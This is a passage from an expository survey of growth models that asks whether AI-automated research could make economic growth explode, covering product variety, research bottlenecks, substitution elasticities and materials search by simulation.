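Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, conclude that a growth explosion is not imminent. They begin with a formula from Jones, g_A = n/(β − f_A), the version with a feedback of 1. With β = 0.66, it gives explosive growth once machines do 66 percent of research tasks. Their own models drop the feature that drives the explosion above, the use of output to buy AI. Instead, researchers develop knowledge about AI, which grows according to its own equation.

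In one of the models, AI knowledge, M, multiplies the researchers who improve general productivity, and general productivity in turn multiplies the researchers who improve AI. With all the parallel-research exponents set to 1, the model reduces to

g_A = M R_1 A^(−β) and g_M = A R_2 M^(−θ)

where R_1 and R_2 are the numbers of researchers in the two fields, and θ is research difficulty in AI. If both groups grow at the rate n, steady growth is

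g_A = n(1 + θ)/(βθ − 1)

Growth explodes if βθ is below 1. Otherwise it still depends on the number of people, so growth eventually stops if the population is constant. Since A multiplies labour in this model, the appropriate national β is about 1.9, and growth explodes if θ is below about 0.54. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.2 for computer chips would be well inside that range. Almeida and colleagues call the explosive parameter combinations "perhaps unlikely", but that judgement depends heavily on θ.

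Another of their models lets AI raise the exponent λ. Since λ rises with the logarithm of AI knowledge and has no upper limit, growth keeps accelerating whenever the population grows and collapses whenever it shrinks. We can infer little from this result about what automation would do if λ stayed at or below 1.

The paper's concern that a shrinking population will end growth still applies under partial automation. If productivity initially grows by 1 percent a year, the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, and β is 3.1, fully automating research while leaving production unchanged raises the ceiling on productivity only from about 1.6 to about 1.9 times its starting level.

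Almeida and colleagues chose not to model AI that could do all human work, which they described in January 2024 as science fiction. That choice has dated quickly, since less than two years later an AI system wrote a new proof of the condition for explosive growth. Their calculations still apply to AI that only assists people, but not to machines that an economy can buy in place of researchers, the case where the fixed-research-input assumption fails.

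## Automated research when effort spreads over more products

In semi-endogenous theory, machines have to overcome rising research difficulty before growth can explode. In fully endogenous theory, β is 0, so research does not get harder. Growth stays steady because a larger population develops more products and spreads its researchers over them. Whether machine researchers would spread out in the same way depends on what determines the number of products, a question that mattered less while people did the research.

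### How a larger market absorbs research

Young took the mechanism from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who studied the history of ship design in the 1930s. Gilfillan noticed that inventors meet the same need with many devices. James Watt designed a guide for the piston rod of his steam engine, and a 1901 book listed 20 ways to do the same job. If a bigger market attracts more such alternatives, and each needs its own researchers, total research can rise without any single product improving faster.

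In the model, a firm that wants to sell a product in the next period must first hire f e^(μG) workers, where G is the ratio of the new quality to the old and f and μ are constants. Part of this cost is the price of making any product at all. The rest is research, and it rises steeply with the size of the improvement. Better products sell more. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between products, 1 percent higher quality raises demand by σ − 1 percent. Firms improve quality until another 1 percent would raise their costs by the same percentage as their sales, which happens at

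μG = σ − 1

Population does not appear in this condition. With σ = 4 and μ = 2, every product gets 50 percent better each period and needs about 20f workers, whatever the country's population.

Population determines the number of products instead. Firms enter until profits just cover their costs, so twice as many consumers support twice as many products. Income per person rises once, by 26 percent at σ = 4, because people gain from variety. Two identical countries that open to trade with each other get the same gain. A subsidy that refunds a fixed share of research costs also changes only the number of products, whereas a subsidy that increases with the size of the improvement raises growth permanently.

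Young acknowledges that growth is exactly independent of population only under a particular form of demand. If buyers cared less about quality when they had more products to choose from, larger economies would grow more slowly. The result also requires that new products not make later ones cheaper to invent. If they do, variety grows faster in larger economies, which brings back the acceleration that Young wanted to remove.

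### What the number of products follows

This section extends Ha and Howitt's general equation to automated research; the extension is not in their paper. With β = 0 the equation becomes g_A = d (X/Q)^λ, so productivity growth changes only if research per product changes. Suppose, as before, that machines do a fraction f_A of research tasks and that capital grows as fast as output. Research input X then grows at n + f_A g_A/(1 − α), and output at n + g_A/(1 − α). Subtracting the growth of Q from that of X gives the growth of research per product, which has three possible outcomes.

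| Products (Q) grow in proportion to | Growth rate of research per product | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Population | f_A g_A/(1 − α) | accelerates if f_A is above 0 |
| Research input | 0 | constant |
| Output | −(1 − f_A) g_A/(1 − α) | constant if f_A = 1, otherwise slows |

If products follow population, any automation of research makes growth explosive, because population growth cancels out but machines keep multiplying without a matching rise in products. With λ = 1, a labour share of 0.6 and initial productivity growth of 1 percent, the equation gives infinite productivity after 60 years if machines do all research, and after 120 years if they do half. At the national β of 3.1, however, automating all research without automating production leaves growth semi-endogenous. Under this rule, growth is therefore more explosive in the theory where population matters least for growth.

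Laboratories used machines long before AI, so some of this acceleration should already be visible. If machines had done 30 percent of research tasks since 1950, productivity growth would have risen from 1 percent to about 1.5 percent within 70 years. American data show no such rise. This could be because λ is small or because the number of products grew faster than the population.

If the number of products rises in proportion to research input, automation does not change how fast product quality grows. Young's model gives this result when machines can do everything a firm's workers do. The machines then count as extra workers, and ten times the workforce supports ten times as many products, each improving as fast as before. The added variety still raises income per person by a factor of 2.2 at σ = 4. If the number of products kept growing by 9 percent a year, variety would add 3 percentage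 points to annual income growth, even though quality growth stayed constant.

This rule also fits the steady American growth rate, but it does so almost by definition unless someone counts the products. The records for corn and computer chips are evidence against it.

Output works as the measure only when it can buy all of the research. Ha and Howitt's spending version meets this condition by dividing both research spending and GDP by A, so that research per product equals the share of GDP spent on research. Growth then depends on that share, whether people or machines do the research. Both quantities have to be divided by A. If the number of products kept following GDP divided by A, but machine research stopped getting more expensive as technology advanced, research per product would rise in proportion to A and growth would accelerate again.

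### Whether new products would keep up

The number of products depends on the cost of launching one. In their model of products that run out of improvements, Aghion and colleagues assume that each launch takes a fixed amount of labour, so its cost rises with wages. Profits per firm rise at the same rate, and the number of products follows the population. If launch costs rose faster than profits, fewer firms would enter, research per product would rise, and growth would explode.

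They cite two kinds of American evidence for the assumption. Revenue per firm rises with productivity, both over time and across states, which suggests that entry costs rise too. The number of firms has also grown roughly in line with population, and the number of research workers per firm has been fairly stable. Both findings come from an economy in which people did the work of starting firms as well as the research.

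Automation could make research grow faster than the number of products. Suppose machines became good at improving products, but launching one still took founders, licences and salespeople. The number of products would then grow with the population, and research per product would rise, as in the first row of the table. If machines could also launch products cheaply, the number of products would grow along with research, and quality would keep growing at a steady rate. An economy could start in one situation and move to the other.

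### The gains from having fewer products

If growth depends on research per product, an economy can also speed up growth by cutting the number of products. Trammell showed in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that this has extreme consequences in almost all models of this family.

Suppose quality grows by 1 percent a year, λ is 1 and σ is 4. Halving the range of products, with the same researchers, immediately lowers income by 21 percent because people lose variety. But quality now grows by 2 percent a year, so income catches up with its original path after 23 years and stays above it from then on. If people discount the future at 4 percent a year and have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their welfare, halving the range is worth a permanent 2 percent rise in consumption. Cutting it to a sixteenth is worth a permanent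 17-fold rise.

Deeper cuts to the range of products bring still larger gains, without limit. An economy that shrank its range towards zero fast enough could reach infinite output by any chosen date, however soon. This happens because the models let large quantities of the remaining goods make up for the missing ones. It also requires that the number of products can become arbitrarily small and that researchers can switch between products instantly. Trammell argues that the gains would still be large under more realistic assumptions, and that any country could have achieved them long ago. None of the growth economists at Stanford, including Jones, had noticed the problem.

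*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a later version of the argument, quantifies the inefficiency. Under standard assumptions, permanently reducing product variety to early modern levels would be worth as much as multiplying consumption by about 100. An economy that passed up such a large gain for centuries would be extremely wasteful, which is strong evidence against models that imply it.

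### Diminishing returns and other replies

Young's original model avoids this because extra research on one product achieves very little. With μ = 2 and products that improve by 50 percent each period, putting a thousand times as many workers on each product would make quality grow less than four times as fast. Young found that the market develops too many products and improves them too slowly, but the waste is moderate. If people value the next period half as much as the current one, and σ is 4, the best plan develops a twentieth as many products as the market does and triples their quality each period instead of raising it by 50 percent. The gain is worth about 47 percent more consumption in every later period.

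After Trammell and Jones pointed out the problem to them, Aghion and colleagues added a ceiling on how fast any product can improve. They set it high enough that firms in their market economy never reach it, so it removes the absurd optimum without changing the model's other results. For the same reason, the firm data they match cannot be used to test whether the ceiling exists.

The 2026 paper objects that such severely diminishing returns are empirically questionable and leave the theory with little to explain. Product proliferation was meant to explain why many more researchers did not bring much faster growth. But if extra researchers achieve almost nothing on any given product, growth would hardly have accelerated even without it.

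The estimates that favour fully endogenous theory illustrate the difficulty. Ha and Howitt's best fit with β = 0 had λ = 0.07, and Ang and Madsen's values were no higher than 0.075. At λ = 0.07, cutting the number of products to a sixteenth in the example above would be equivalent to giving up more than half of consumption. A λ this small therefore avoids the absurd gains, but it would also explain the steady American growth rate without any product proliferation.

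Another option is to drop the assumption that more of the old goods can replace new ones. If people tire of existing products, having fewer products could be a real loss. In an exchange under the post, Trammell agreed that such a model could produce steady measured growth, but only if its conditions were set "in just the right way".

Pietro Peretto has worked on a different weakness, the double knife-edge. The model in *Robust endogenous growth* (Peretto 2018) gives steady growth over a broad range of parameter values instead of at a single exact one. *Super-robust endogenous growth* (Massari and Peretto 2026) allows increasing, constant or decreasing returns to the knowledge that firms build up. Suppose returns are increasing, so that doubling a firm's knowledge more than doubles its output. Higher profits then attract new firms, each firm's share of the market shrinks, and the return to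 further research falls back to a constant. The paper's estimates for a panel of countries since the industrial revolution point to increasing returns.

Trammell accepts that these models avoid the knife-edge but thinks they make the problem of excess variety worse. If returns to knowledge are increasing, only new firms stop growth from accelerating. Tom Davidson had already noticed in 2021 that, for most parameter values in Peretto's 2018 model, a fixed range of products and a constant research effort would give explosive growth. Automated research would also push growth to accelerate, so growth in these models stays steady only if new products appear as fast as machines add to research.

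### Two forecasts for automation

Trammell draws two forecasts from fully endogenous theory, depending on how its defenders answer the excess-variety argument. If there is a maximum rate at which each product can improve, full automation raises growth without limit, but output stays finite at every date. Trammell finds a maximum rate believable, since perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes.

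Suppose efficiency grows at its ceiling of 2 percent a year and machines do all the work. Robots then build more robots, and the robot population's growth rate rises with robots' efficiency, doubling about every 35 years. A population that grew by 5 percent a year at first would grow by 10 percent a year after 35 years and by 20 percent a year after 70. Output grows at most double-exponentially, meaning its growth rate grows exponentially. If people still did their present share of production, output per person would instead grow at a steady 3.3 percent a year.

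*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives a reason to expect limits of this kind. Duplicated research adds almost nothing, so faster progress requires ways to divide a research problem, coordinate the parts and combine the results. This limit may not be permanent, because people or machines may find better ways to organize research.

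The other forecast follows if the economy really has wasted its research on too many products. Automated researchers that coordinated on a narrow range could then bring extremely fast growth, even if they could not build anything or copy themselves and were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers several generations ago. Trammell considers this much less plausible. In these models, human researchers spread across many products because each innovator needs a patent or trade secret to recover their costs. Owners of automated researchers would also need to recover their costs, so automated researchers would concentrate on a narrow range only if a single owner controlled most of them or a government paid for the research, as it could have done with human researchers.

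## Bottlenecks from research tasks left to people

The formulas for explosive growth multiply the work of machines by the work of people, so enough machines can make up for any shortage of researchers. Many projects do not work that way. If software designs a thousand experiments in an afternoon and a technician can run three a day, faster software does not speed up the project. The slow step may be clinical trials in drug development, making samples in materials research, or waiting for computing power in AI research. When the slowest tasks limit progress in this way, the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, σ, is below 1.

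### One slow step in ten

Divide research into many equally important tasks. Machines do a fraction f_A of them and people do the rest. Let M be the amount of work that machines put into each of their tasks, and H the amount that people put into each of theirs. At σ = 0.5, research input X follows from

1/X = f_A/M + (1 − f_A)/H

Suppose a project has ten steps of ten weeks each, and machines take over nine of them. If the machines are ten times as fast as people, the project takes 19 weeks instead of 100, and a laboratory finishes 5.3 times as many projects a year. Machines a hundred times as fast cut the project to 10.9 weeks, and infinitely fast machines cut it to 10. People still need ten weeks for the remaining step, so research input can rise at most tenfold, however fast the machines are.

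For any σ below 1, research input with infinitely fast machines is

X = H (1 − f_A)^(−σ/(1−σ))

If f_A stays fixed, X is a fixed multiple of the human work and grows only at the population growth rate, n. When λ = 1, steady growth still requires research input to grow β times as fast as productivity, so productivity growth returns to n/β, the rate in Jones's model with human researchers. Output can still be spent on more machines, but they no longer add research, so the feedback from output to research disappears.

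Tenfold research input has a lasting effect only on the level of productivity, which it eventually raises by a factor of 10^(1/β), or 2.1 at β = 3.1. If productivity and the population were both growing by 1 percent a year before the machines arrived, productivity is 46 percent above its old path after ten years and 87 percent above it after fifty. Productivity growth eventually settles at 0.32 percent a year with or without the machines.

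In this example, the researchers stay in their old jobs. If everyone replaced by a machine moves to the remaining tasks, H rises tenfold too. Research input then rises a hundredfold and productivity ends up 4.4 times higher, but long-run growth is still n/β.

### Automation that keeps going

The result changes if machines keep taking over more tasks. Each time they take over half of the tasks that people still do, research has half as many slow tasks and twice as many people on each one. At σ = 0.5, with machines so plentiful that only people hold research back, research input quadruples. Going from 99 to 99.5 percent automation therefore adds as much, in proportion, as going from 0 to 50 percent. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks every year, research input grows at

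g_X = n + x/(1 − σ)

With x = 2 percent, n = 1 percent and σ = 0.5, research input grows by 5 percent a year. With β = 3.1, this supports productivity growth of 1.6 percent a year, five times the rate without further automation. Growth stays at that rate as long as automation continues at the same pace.

For growth to explode, automation has to speed up as technology improves. Suppose each 1 percent rise in productivity lets machines take over γ percent of the remaining human research tasks, so that x = γ g_A. The balance condition then gives

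g_A = n / (β − γ/(1 − σ))

The denominator plays the same role as D did when σ was 1. Growth explodes if it is negative, which requires γ to exceed β(1 − σ). At β = 3.1, γ must exceed 1.55 if σ = 0.5 and 2.17 if σ = 0.3, so automation has to proceed faster when tasks are harder to substitute for one another.

Explosive growth also requires the supply of machines to grow fast enough. If people keep their present share of production, capital per person rises by only about 1.67 percent for each 1 percent rise in productivity. Research input cannot grow faster than the machines that do nearly all the research, so this is too slow for explosive growth when β = 3.1. Either machines would also have to take over much of production, or research machines would have to improve much faster than ordinary equipment, as computers have done.

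Davidson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their model of research sectors that help one another. Bottlenecks in the model do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough.

### How easily machines replace researchers

*R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimates how easily research capital and researchers replace each other in the United States. It uses data for 1968 to 2019 and counts patent applications as new ideas. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 0.7 to 0.8, significantly below 1.

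In their data, capital was the scarce input. The stock of research capital grew by 3.4 percent a year and the number of researchers by 2.1 percent. But researchers also became about 1 percent more productive each year, while the productivity of capital moved in cycles, and on average the effective supply of capital lagged behind that of researchers. If that is right, cheap machines would first relieve the shortage of capital, and people would become the bottleneck only later.

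The capital series is the study's weak point. Growiec and colleagues built it by adding up past research and development investment and writing off 15 percent of the stock each year. The American national accounts count researchers' pay as part of that investment, so the series measures accumulated research spending more than laboratory equipment.

They also conclude that ideas are not getting harder to find, because patent applications kept pace with the combined inputs. But if a given research effort yields a constant number of new patents, β is still 1, just as it is when the effort yields a constant number of extra bushels of corn.

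The exact elasticity matters a lot. The table assumes that infinitely fast machines take over 90 percent of research tasks, with β = 3.1 and λ = 1. Each figure is a multiple of the level without automation.

| σ | Research input if people stay in their old tasks | Eventual productivity | Research input if people move to the remaining tasks | Eventual productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 27 | 2.9 |
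| 0.5 | 10 | 2.1 | 100 | 4.4 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 9.3 | 10,000 | 19.5 |

At σ = 0.75, the middle of the range that Growiec and colleagues found, the one-off gain is very large, but real machines would produce only part of it. If people stay in their old tasks, machines a thousand times as fast as people would raise research input only 146-fold.

The true σ may be lower. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, point out that an elasticity between capital and labour is an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. When labour becomes expensive, firms automate more tasks, and estimates based on decades of data include that response. For production as a whole, Jones and Tonetti cite estimates from 0.3 to 0.7 and use 0.3.

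A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should be spending a growing share of their income on it. But computers' share of American private-business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Prices fell faster than use grew, as one would expect if the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs is below 1.

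### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti also estimated how much past growth depended on shifting work from people to machines. In their model, output requires many tasks, each done by either people or machines. They used OpenAI's Deep Research to list the essential tasks in each part of the economy and estimate when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

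Total factor productivity in private business grew by 1.2 percent a year over the period. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's did at theirs. They also calculate that at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity would not have happened if machines had improved just as quickly but had never moved beyond the tasks they did in 1950.

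The reason is the same as in the ten-step project. Better machines keep making the automated third of tasks cheaper, so those tasks make up a shrinking share of total cost, and improving them further hardly matters. In the calculation, capital's share of income falls almost to zero, but the actual share was 42 percent in 2023. Most growth came from using improving machines for more tasks.

The estimate depends heavily on the automation dates. If automation was half as fast as Deep Research indicated, the machines' advantage in productivity growth falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1, and the method no longer implies a sizeable loss from freezing. The 87 percent figure is less sensitive to σ. It falls to 57 percent at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134 percent at σ = 0.5, meaning that productivity would have declined. The exercise also assumes that inventors would have kept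 improving the same machines at the same speed with no new tasks to use them for.

These figures describe production, but they give a rough idea of how fast automation has responded to progress. Each 1 percent rise in productivity went with the automation of about 1.4 percent of the remaining human tasks. If research tasks followed the same pattern, γ would be 1.4, slightly below the threshold of 1.55 for σ = 0.5 and well below the threshold of 2.17 for σ = 0.3. Growth would be much faster than without automation but would not explode. The dates are uncertain, however, so γ could easily exceed 1.55.

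### How soon the last tasks could go

Jones and Tonetti extended their model into the future by letting ideas improve the machines and letting output fund research. The strength of this feedback, Φ, is the research input that a 1 percent rise in ideas eventually funds, divided by research difficulty. As in the simpler models, growth explodes if Φ is above 1.

In the first of two settings, machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business since 1950, and Φ is 0.95. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the old trend. The long-run growth rate is 19 percent a year, but the economy approaches it extremely slowly. A rough calculation from the historical averages gives a Φ of about 1, so the data cannot settle whether growth in this setting would eventually explode.

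In the second setting, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, and Φ is 2.06. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. If they must, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. In the first setting, whether machines can eventually do everything makes almost no difference for 75 years.

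Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not speed up much until machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that hold it back. Computers took over matrix algebra long ago, but people still have to choose which calculations are worth doing and which hypotheses to test.

Others expect the remaining tasks to be automated much sooner. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones and Tonetti, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to come earlier than they assume. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including production bottlenecks, and judged that none decisively rules it out. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports simulations in which growth may exceed 20 percent when AI does only 30 percent of economically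 useful tasks.

That last result is compatible with bottlenecks, which mainly limit how long fast growth lasts. How fast output grows for a while depends on how quickly the tasks are automated. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise output by only 18 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 50 percent at σ = 0.5. These are one-off gains in the level of output, but a gain of 50 percent within two years is growth of 22 percent a year.

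Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are already exploding and that explosive growth is possible in standard growth theory. But they consider growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Growth of 4.7 percent a year would double income in 15 years, and 16.6 percent would multiply it by ten.

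In their view, double-digit growth needs five things at once. Automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on the goods that machines make, instead of shifting to care, personal services or scarce land. Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI must not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value. Finally, AI has to automate research well enough that technology advances explosively.

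The second requirement reflects the same bottleneck from the buyer's side, because goods that still need people take up a growing share of spending. But the listed requirements may be too strict. In Jones and Tonetti's second setting, growth comes close to 10 percent by 2040 while people still do essential tasks. Epoch AI's simulations produce double-digit growth long before automation reaches the whole economy.

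Coey observes in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. The model is therefore unlikely to persuade people who think AI differs from earlier machines. Jones and Tonetti measured the pace of automation over decades in which engineers usually had to build a separate machine for each kind of task. A system that can learn most tasks could take them over much faster, and past automation is little guide to how much faster.

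Moll has bet money on the slower view. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is about whether real American GDP per person will, in any quarter through 2033, be at least 15 percent above its highest level from a year or more earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rebound from a recession does not count. Moll and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. At those odds, the three need only put the chance of such growth above 20 percent for the bet to be worth taking. Moll would still win if growth reached 12 percent in one of those years, although Moll and Imas consider even that extremely unlikely.

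## Materials search by simulation

Chemists increasingly look for new materials by calculation. A computer can estimate whether a hypothetical crystal would be stable much faster than a laboratory can make it. Output can buy as many of these calculations as anyone wants, so their effect on growth depends on how much one more adds after a million have been run. Economists model this kind of research as a search through candidates of varying quality. These models also offer a possible explanation for research difficulty, β.

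### The best of N draws

Suppose every candidate material has a quality, such as the charge it stores per gram, and testing one is like drawing a quality at random. Only the best material found so far matters, because users can ignore the rest. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, built a growth model on this idea.

The result depends on how rare very good candidates are. In a Pareto distribution with exponent θ, the share of candidates better than x is x^(−θ), where the worst candidate has quality 1. With θ = 3.1, about 12 percent of candidates are more than twice as good as the worst, and one in 1,260 is more than ten times as good. After N draws, the best candidate typically has the quality that one candidate in N exceeds. Setting x^(−θ) equal to 1/N gives

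best quality = N^(1/θ)

A thousand draws therefore give a best quality of about 9.3, and ten thousand give about 19.5. Each tenfold increase in draws multiplies the best quality by 2.1.

Now let A be the best quality so far and X the number of candidates that researchers test each year. N grows by X a year, so A grows at 1/θ times X/N. Since N equals A^θ,

g_A = (1/θ) X A^(−θ)

This is the idea production function with λ = 1, a constant number of product lines and β = θ. Research gets harder because, after N draws, the chance that the next one beats the record is only about 1/N. The lecture notes *Innovation as a search process* show that a new record beats the old one by 1/(θ − 1) on average, or 48 percent at θ = 3.1, however good the old one was.

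Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, inferred the Pareto shape from American trends since 1957. The number of industrial researchers had grown greatly and productivity had kept rising, but annual domestic patents had stayed roughly flat. If inventors patent a fixed share of their improvements, a flat patent count can sustain steady growth only if the average patent is a constant percentage improvement, and only Pareto distributions have that property. The argument assumes that patent counts track improvements reliably, which is doubtful, but it gives a reason for the semi-endogenous equation, which Jones had assumed.

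With a constant population of human testers, growth therefore falls to zero, as in Jones's model. Even if the economy could spend output on testing, growth would not explode at θ = 3.1 unless machines also took over much of production.

The notes also describe a version in which researchers learn where to look. Each innovation raises the quality of the worst candidate in proportion to that of the best, so the chance of a new record stays constant. A constant number of researchers then produces constant growth, which makes β 0, and machine researchers bought with output would make growth explode. Kortum's model fits a computer that keeps screening the same kinds of crystal. The version with learning would fit only if each discovery opened up a better set of candidates.

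### When very good candidates are rarer

A Pareto tail is a generous assumption. Most familiar distributions, including the normal distribution that describes people's heights, have thinner tails, so extreme values are much rarer. The table shows what ten times as many draws add under four assumptions. (For the lognormal distribution, the standard deviation of log quality is 1. For the normal distribution, quality is the distance above the average.)

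| Distribution of quality | Best of 10,000 relative to best of 1,000 | Best of 10 billion relative to best of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, θ = 3.1 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Lognormal | 1.88 | 1.44 |
| Exponential | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| Normal | 1.20 | 1.06 |

With an exponential tail, the best quality rises only with the logarithm of the number of draws. Suppose a laboratory has already simulated a billion candidates and the total grows by 35 percent a year, as the number of transistors on a chip did. With the Pareto tail, its best material improves by 11 percent a year for as long as that growth continues. With the exponential tail, it improves by 1.7 percent a year at first and by less than 1 percent a year after about four decades. Research difficulty then rises with the number of candidates already tried, so an estimate of β from the era of slow testing would be too low for the era of fast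 simulation.

Some properties also have an upper limit. A solar cell cannot convert more than 100% of the sunlight it receives into electricity, so near that limit even a thousandfold increase in draws adds almost nothing to efficiency.

### Combining ingredients

New materials are combinations of known elements and compounds, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ingredients. A hundred ingredients form 4,950 pairs, and two hundred form 19,900. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, concluded that growth is limited by the capacity to turn possible combinations into usable ideas, not by the supply of combinations.

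Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, set out how this works. An economy spends a share s of its output on developing the new combinations, and the chance that a combination becomes a useful idea depends on how much the economy spends on it. As ideas accumulate, combinations multiply faster than output, so spending per combination falls towards zero. In that range, halving the spending on each combination halves its chance of success, and the number of new ideas depends only on total spending. Each new idea then costs a fixed amount of output:

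new ideas per year = constant × s × output

When the number of workers is constant, long-run output is proportional to the stock of ideas. Ideas therefore grow at a steady rate that depends on s, which is fully endogenous growth. The model is a borderline case, like the lab-equipment model, with β and the feedback both equal to 1. Tsur and Zemel add that growth requires the return on capital to exceed the rate at which people discount the future, and that an economy that starts with too little capital stops doing research and stagnates.

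*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) combines the two approaches. Each recipe includes or omits each ingredient, so 30 ingredients make 2^30 recipes, or about a billion, and each recipe's quality is a draw from a thin-tailed distribution. With an exponential tail, the best quality rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of recipes, and therefore to the number of ingredients. Doubling the number of ingredients thus doubles the best quality. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does productivity, even without a Pareto tail.

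The result still holds only if the tail has the right thickness. Growth accelerates with a lognormal tail, which is thicker than an exponential one. With a Gompertz tail, which is thinner than an exponential one, the best quality rises by a constant amount each year, so percentage growth falls toward zero.

Jones proposes testing his combinatorial model against Kortum's by the number of new ideas each year. Kortum's model has a Pareto tail, so new ideas are large improvements and a constant number a year is enough for steady growth. In Jones's model the tails are thin and new ideas are small, so their number has to keep rising. Patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which Jones counts as evidence for his model. Kortum found no trend in domestic patents up to about 1990, so the result depends on the period and on which patents one counts.

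In Jones's model, people evaluate the recipes, so growth is semi-endogenous. If computers evaluated them instead, and output paid for the computers, the outcome would depend on the cost of adding an ingredient. With a constant cost per ingredient and an exponential tail, quality would rise in proportion to total spending, as in Weitzman's model, and growth would be fully endogenous. Of the three models, Weitzman's gives this result without further assumptions. Kortum's would give it only if θ happened to equal the strength of the feedback.

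The assumption that each new ingredient takes the same amount of work is hard to justify for simulation, however. Adding a 31st ingredient to 30 doubles the number of recipes, so a computer that simulated every recipe would need as many new simulations for that ingredient as for all the earlier ones. If computing power doubled every two years, the laboratory could add only one ingredient every two years, and percentage growth would fade. To keep up with the growing number of combinations, computers have to predict which recipes are good without simulating them all.

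### AI that ranks candidates

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models this kind of prediction. A predictive model gives each candidate a probability of success. The laboratory then tests the candidates, starting with the most promising, and stops at the first success or when the expected gain from the next test no longer covers its cost.

Better prediction can make a search worth starting as well as shorten it. For example, suppose a working material is worth $10 million and each test costs $10,000, so a test is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least one in 1,000. If one candidate in 10,000 works and the laboratory cannot tell which, it tests nothing. If AI picks out 100 candidates, each with a one in 50 chance, the laboratory has an 87 percent chance of finding a working material and needs 43 tests on average.

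In search models, good ranking is equivalent to drawing more candidates per test. A ranking method that made each test worth 100 random ones would multiply the best quality by 4.4 at θ = 3.1. This gain in level happens once, so sustained growth would require the ranking to keep improving or the number of tests to keep rising.

Agrawal and colleagues emphasize that prediction and testing are complements, so the gains from better prediction may not appear until laboratories can run more tests. Faster tests also help, because laboratories can run them one after another, stop early and use each result to improve the next prediction. With slow tests, they run many at once and pay for all of them, even if the first would have succeeded. Laboratories organized around slow tests may not switch on their own, which Agrawal and colleagues see as a possible reason for public support. In 2023 the Canadian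 government awarded one of its largest research grants ever to laboratories in which AI chooses the experiments and robots run them.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, extend the analysis to growth. In their model, research productivity is the product of productivity in four stages: finding a question, finding an idea, designing a candidate and testing it. If AI makes the design stage 10 percent more productive, the economy's growth rate rises by 10 percent permanently, for example from 2 to 2.2 percent.

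The effect is permanent because Agrawal and colleagues assume that limits on search keep the number of combinations a team can consider proportional to A. The number of possible combinations of A ideas is astronomically larger. The assumption makes β equal to 0, and they say they chose it to match Romer's equation. With β = 3.1, the same improvement would eventually raise the level of productivity by about 3 percent and leave long-run growth unchanged. Multiplying the stages also rules out lasting bottlenecks, even though Agrawal and colleagues expect them.

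AI may also change which candidates researchers consider. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose between combining similar ideas, which is easy, and combining distant ones, which is riskier but brings larger advances. AI makes distant combinations easier, so firms at first become more ambitious. But it also speeds up their competitors, which shortens the time that each innovation is profitable. Under some conditions, further automation therefore pushes firms back towards small advances. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues in which natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent. Such narrowing is a concern for materials search because the formula for the best of N draws assumes independent draws, and ten variations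 on one crystal count for less than ten unrelated crystals.

### GNoME's predicted crystals

The largest materials search so far is GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration), a Google DeepMind project. Its networks predict a crystal's energy from its structure or composition. A crystal counts as stable if splitting into other known compounds would not release energy. Many of the candidate crystals came from swapping atoms in known ones, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*.

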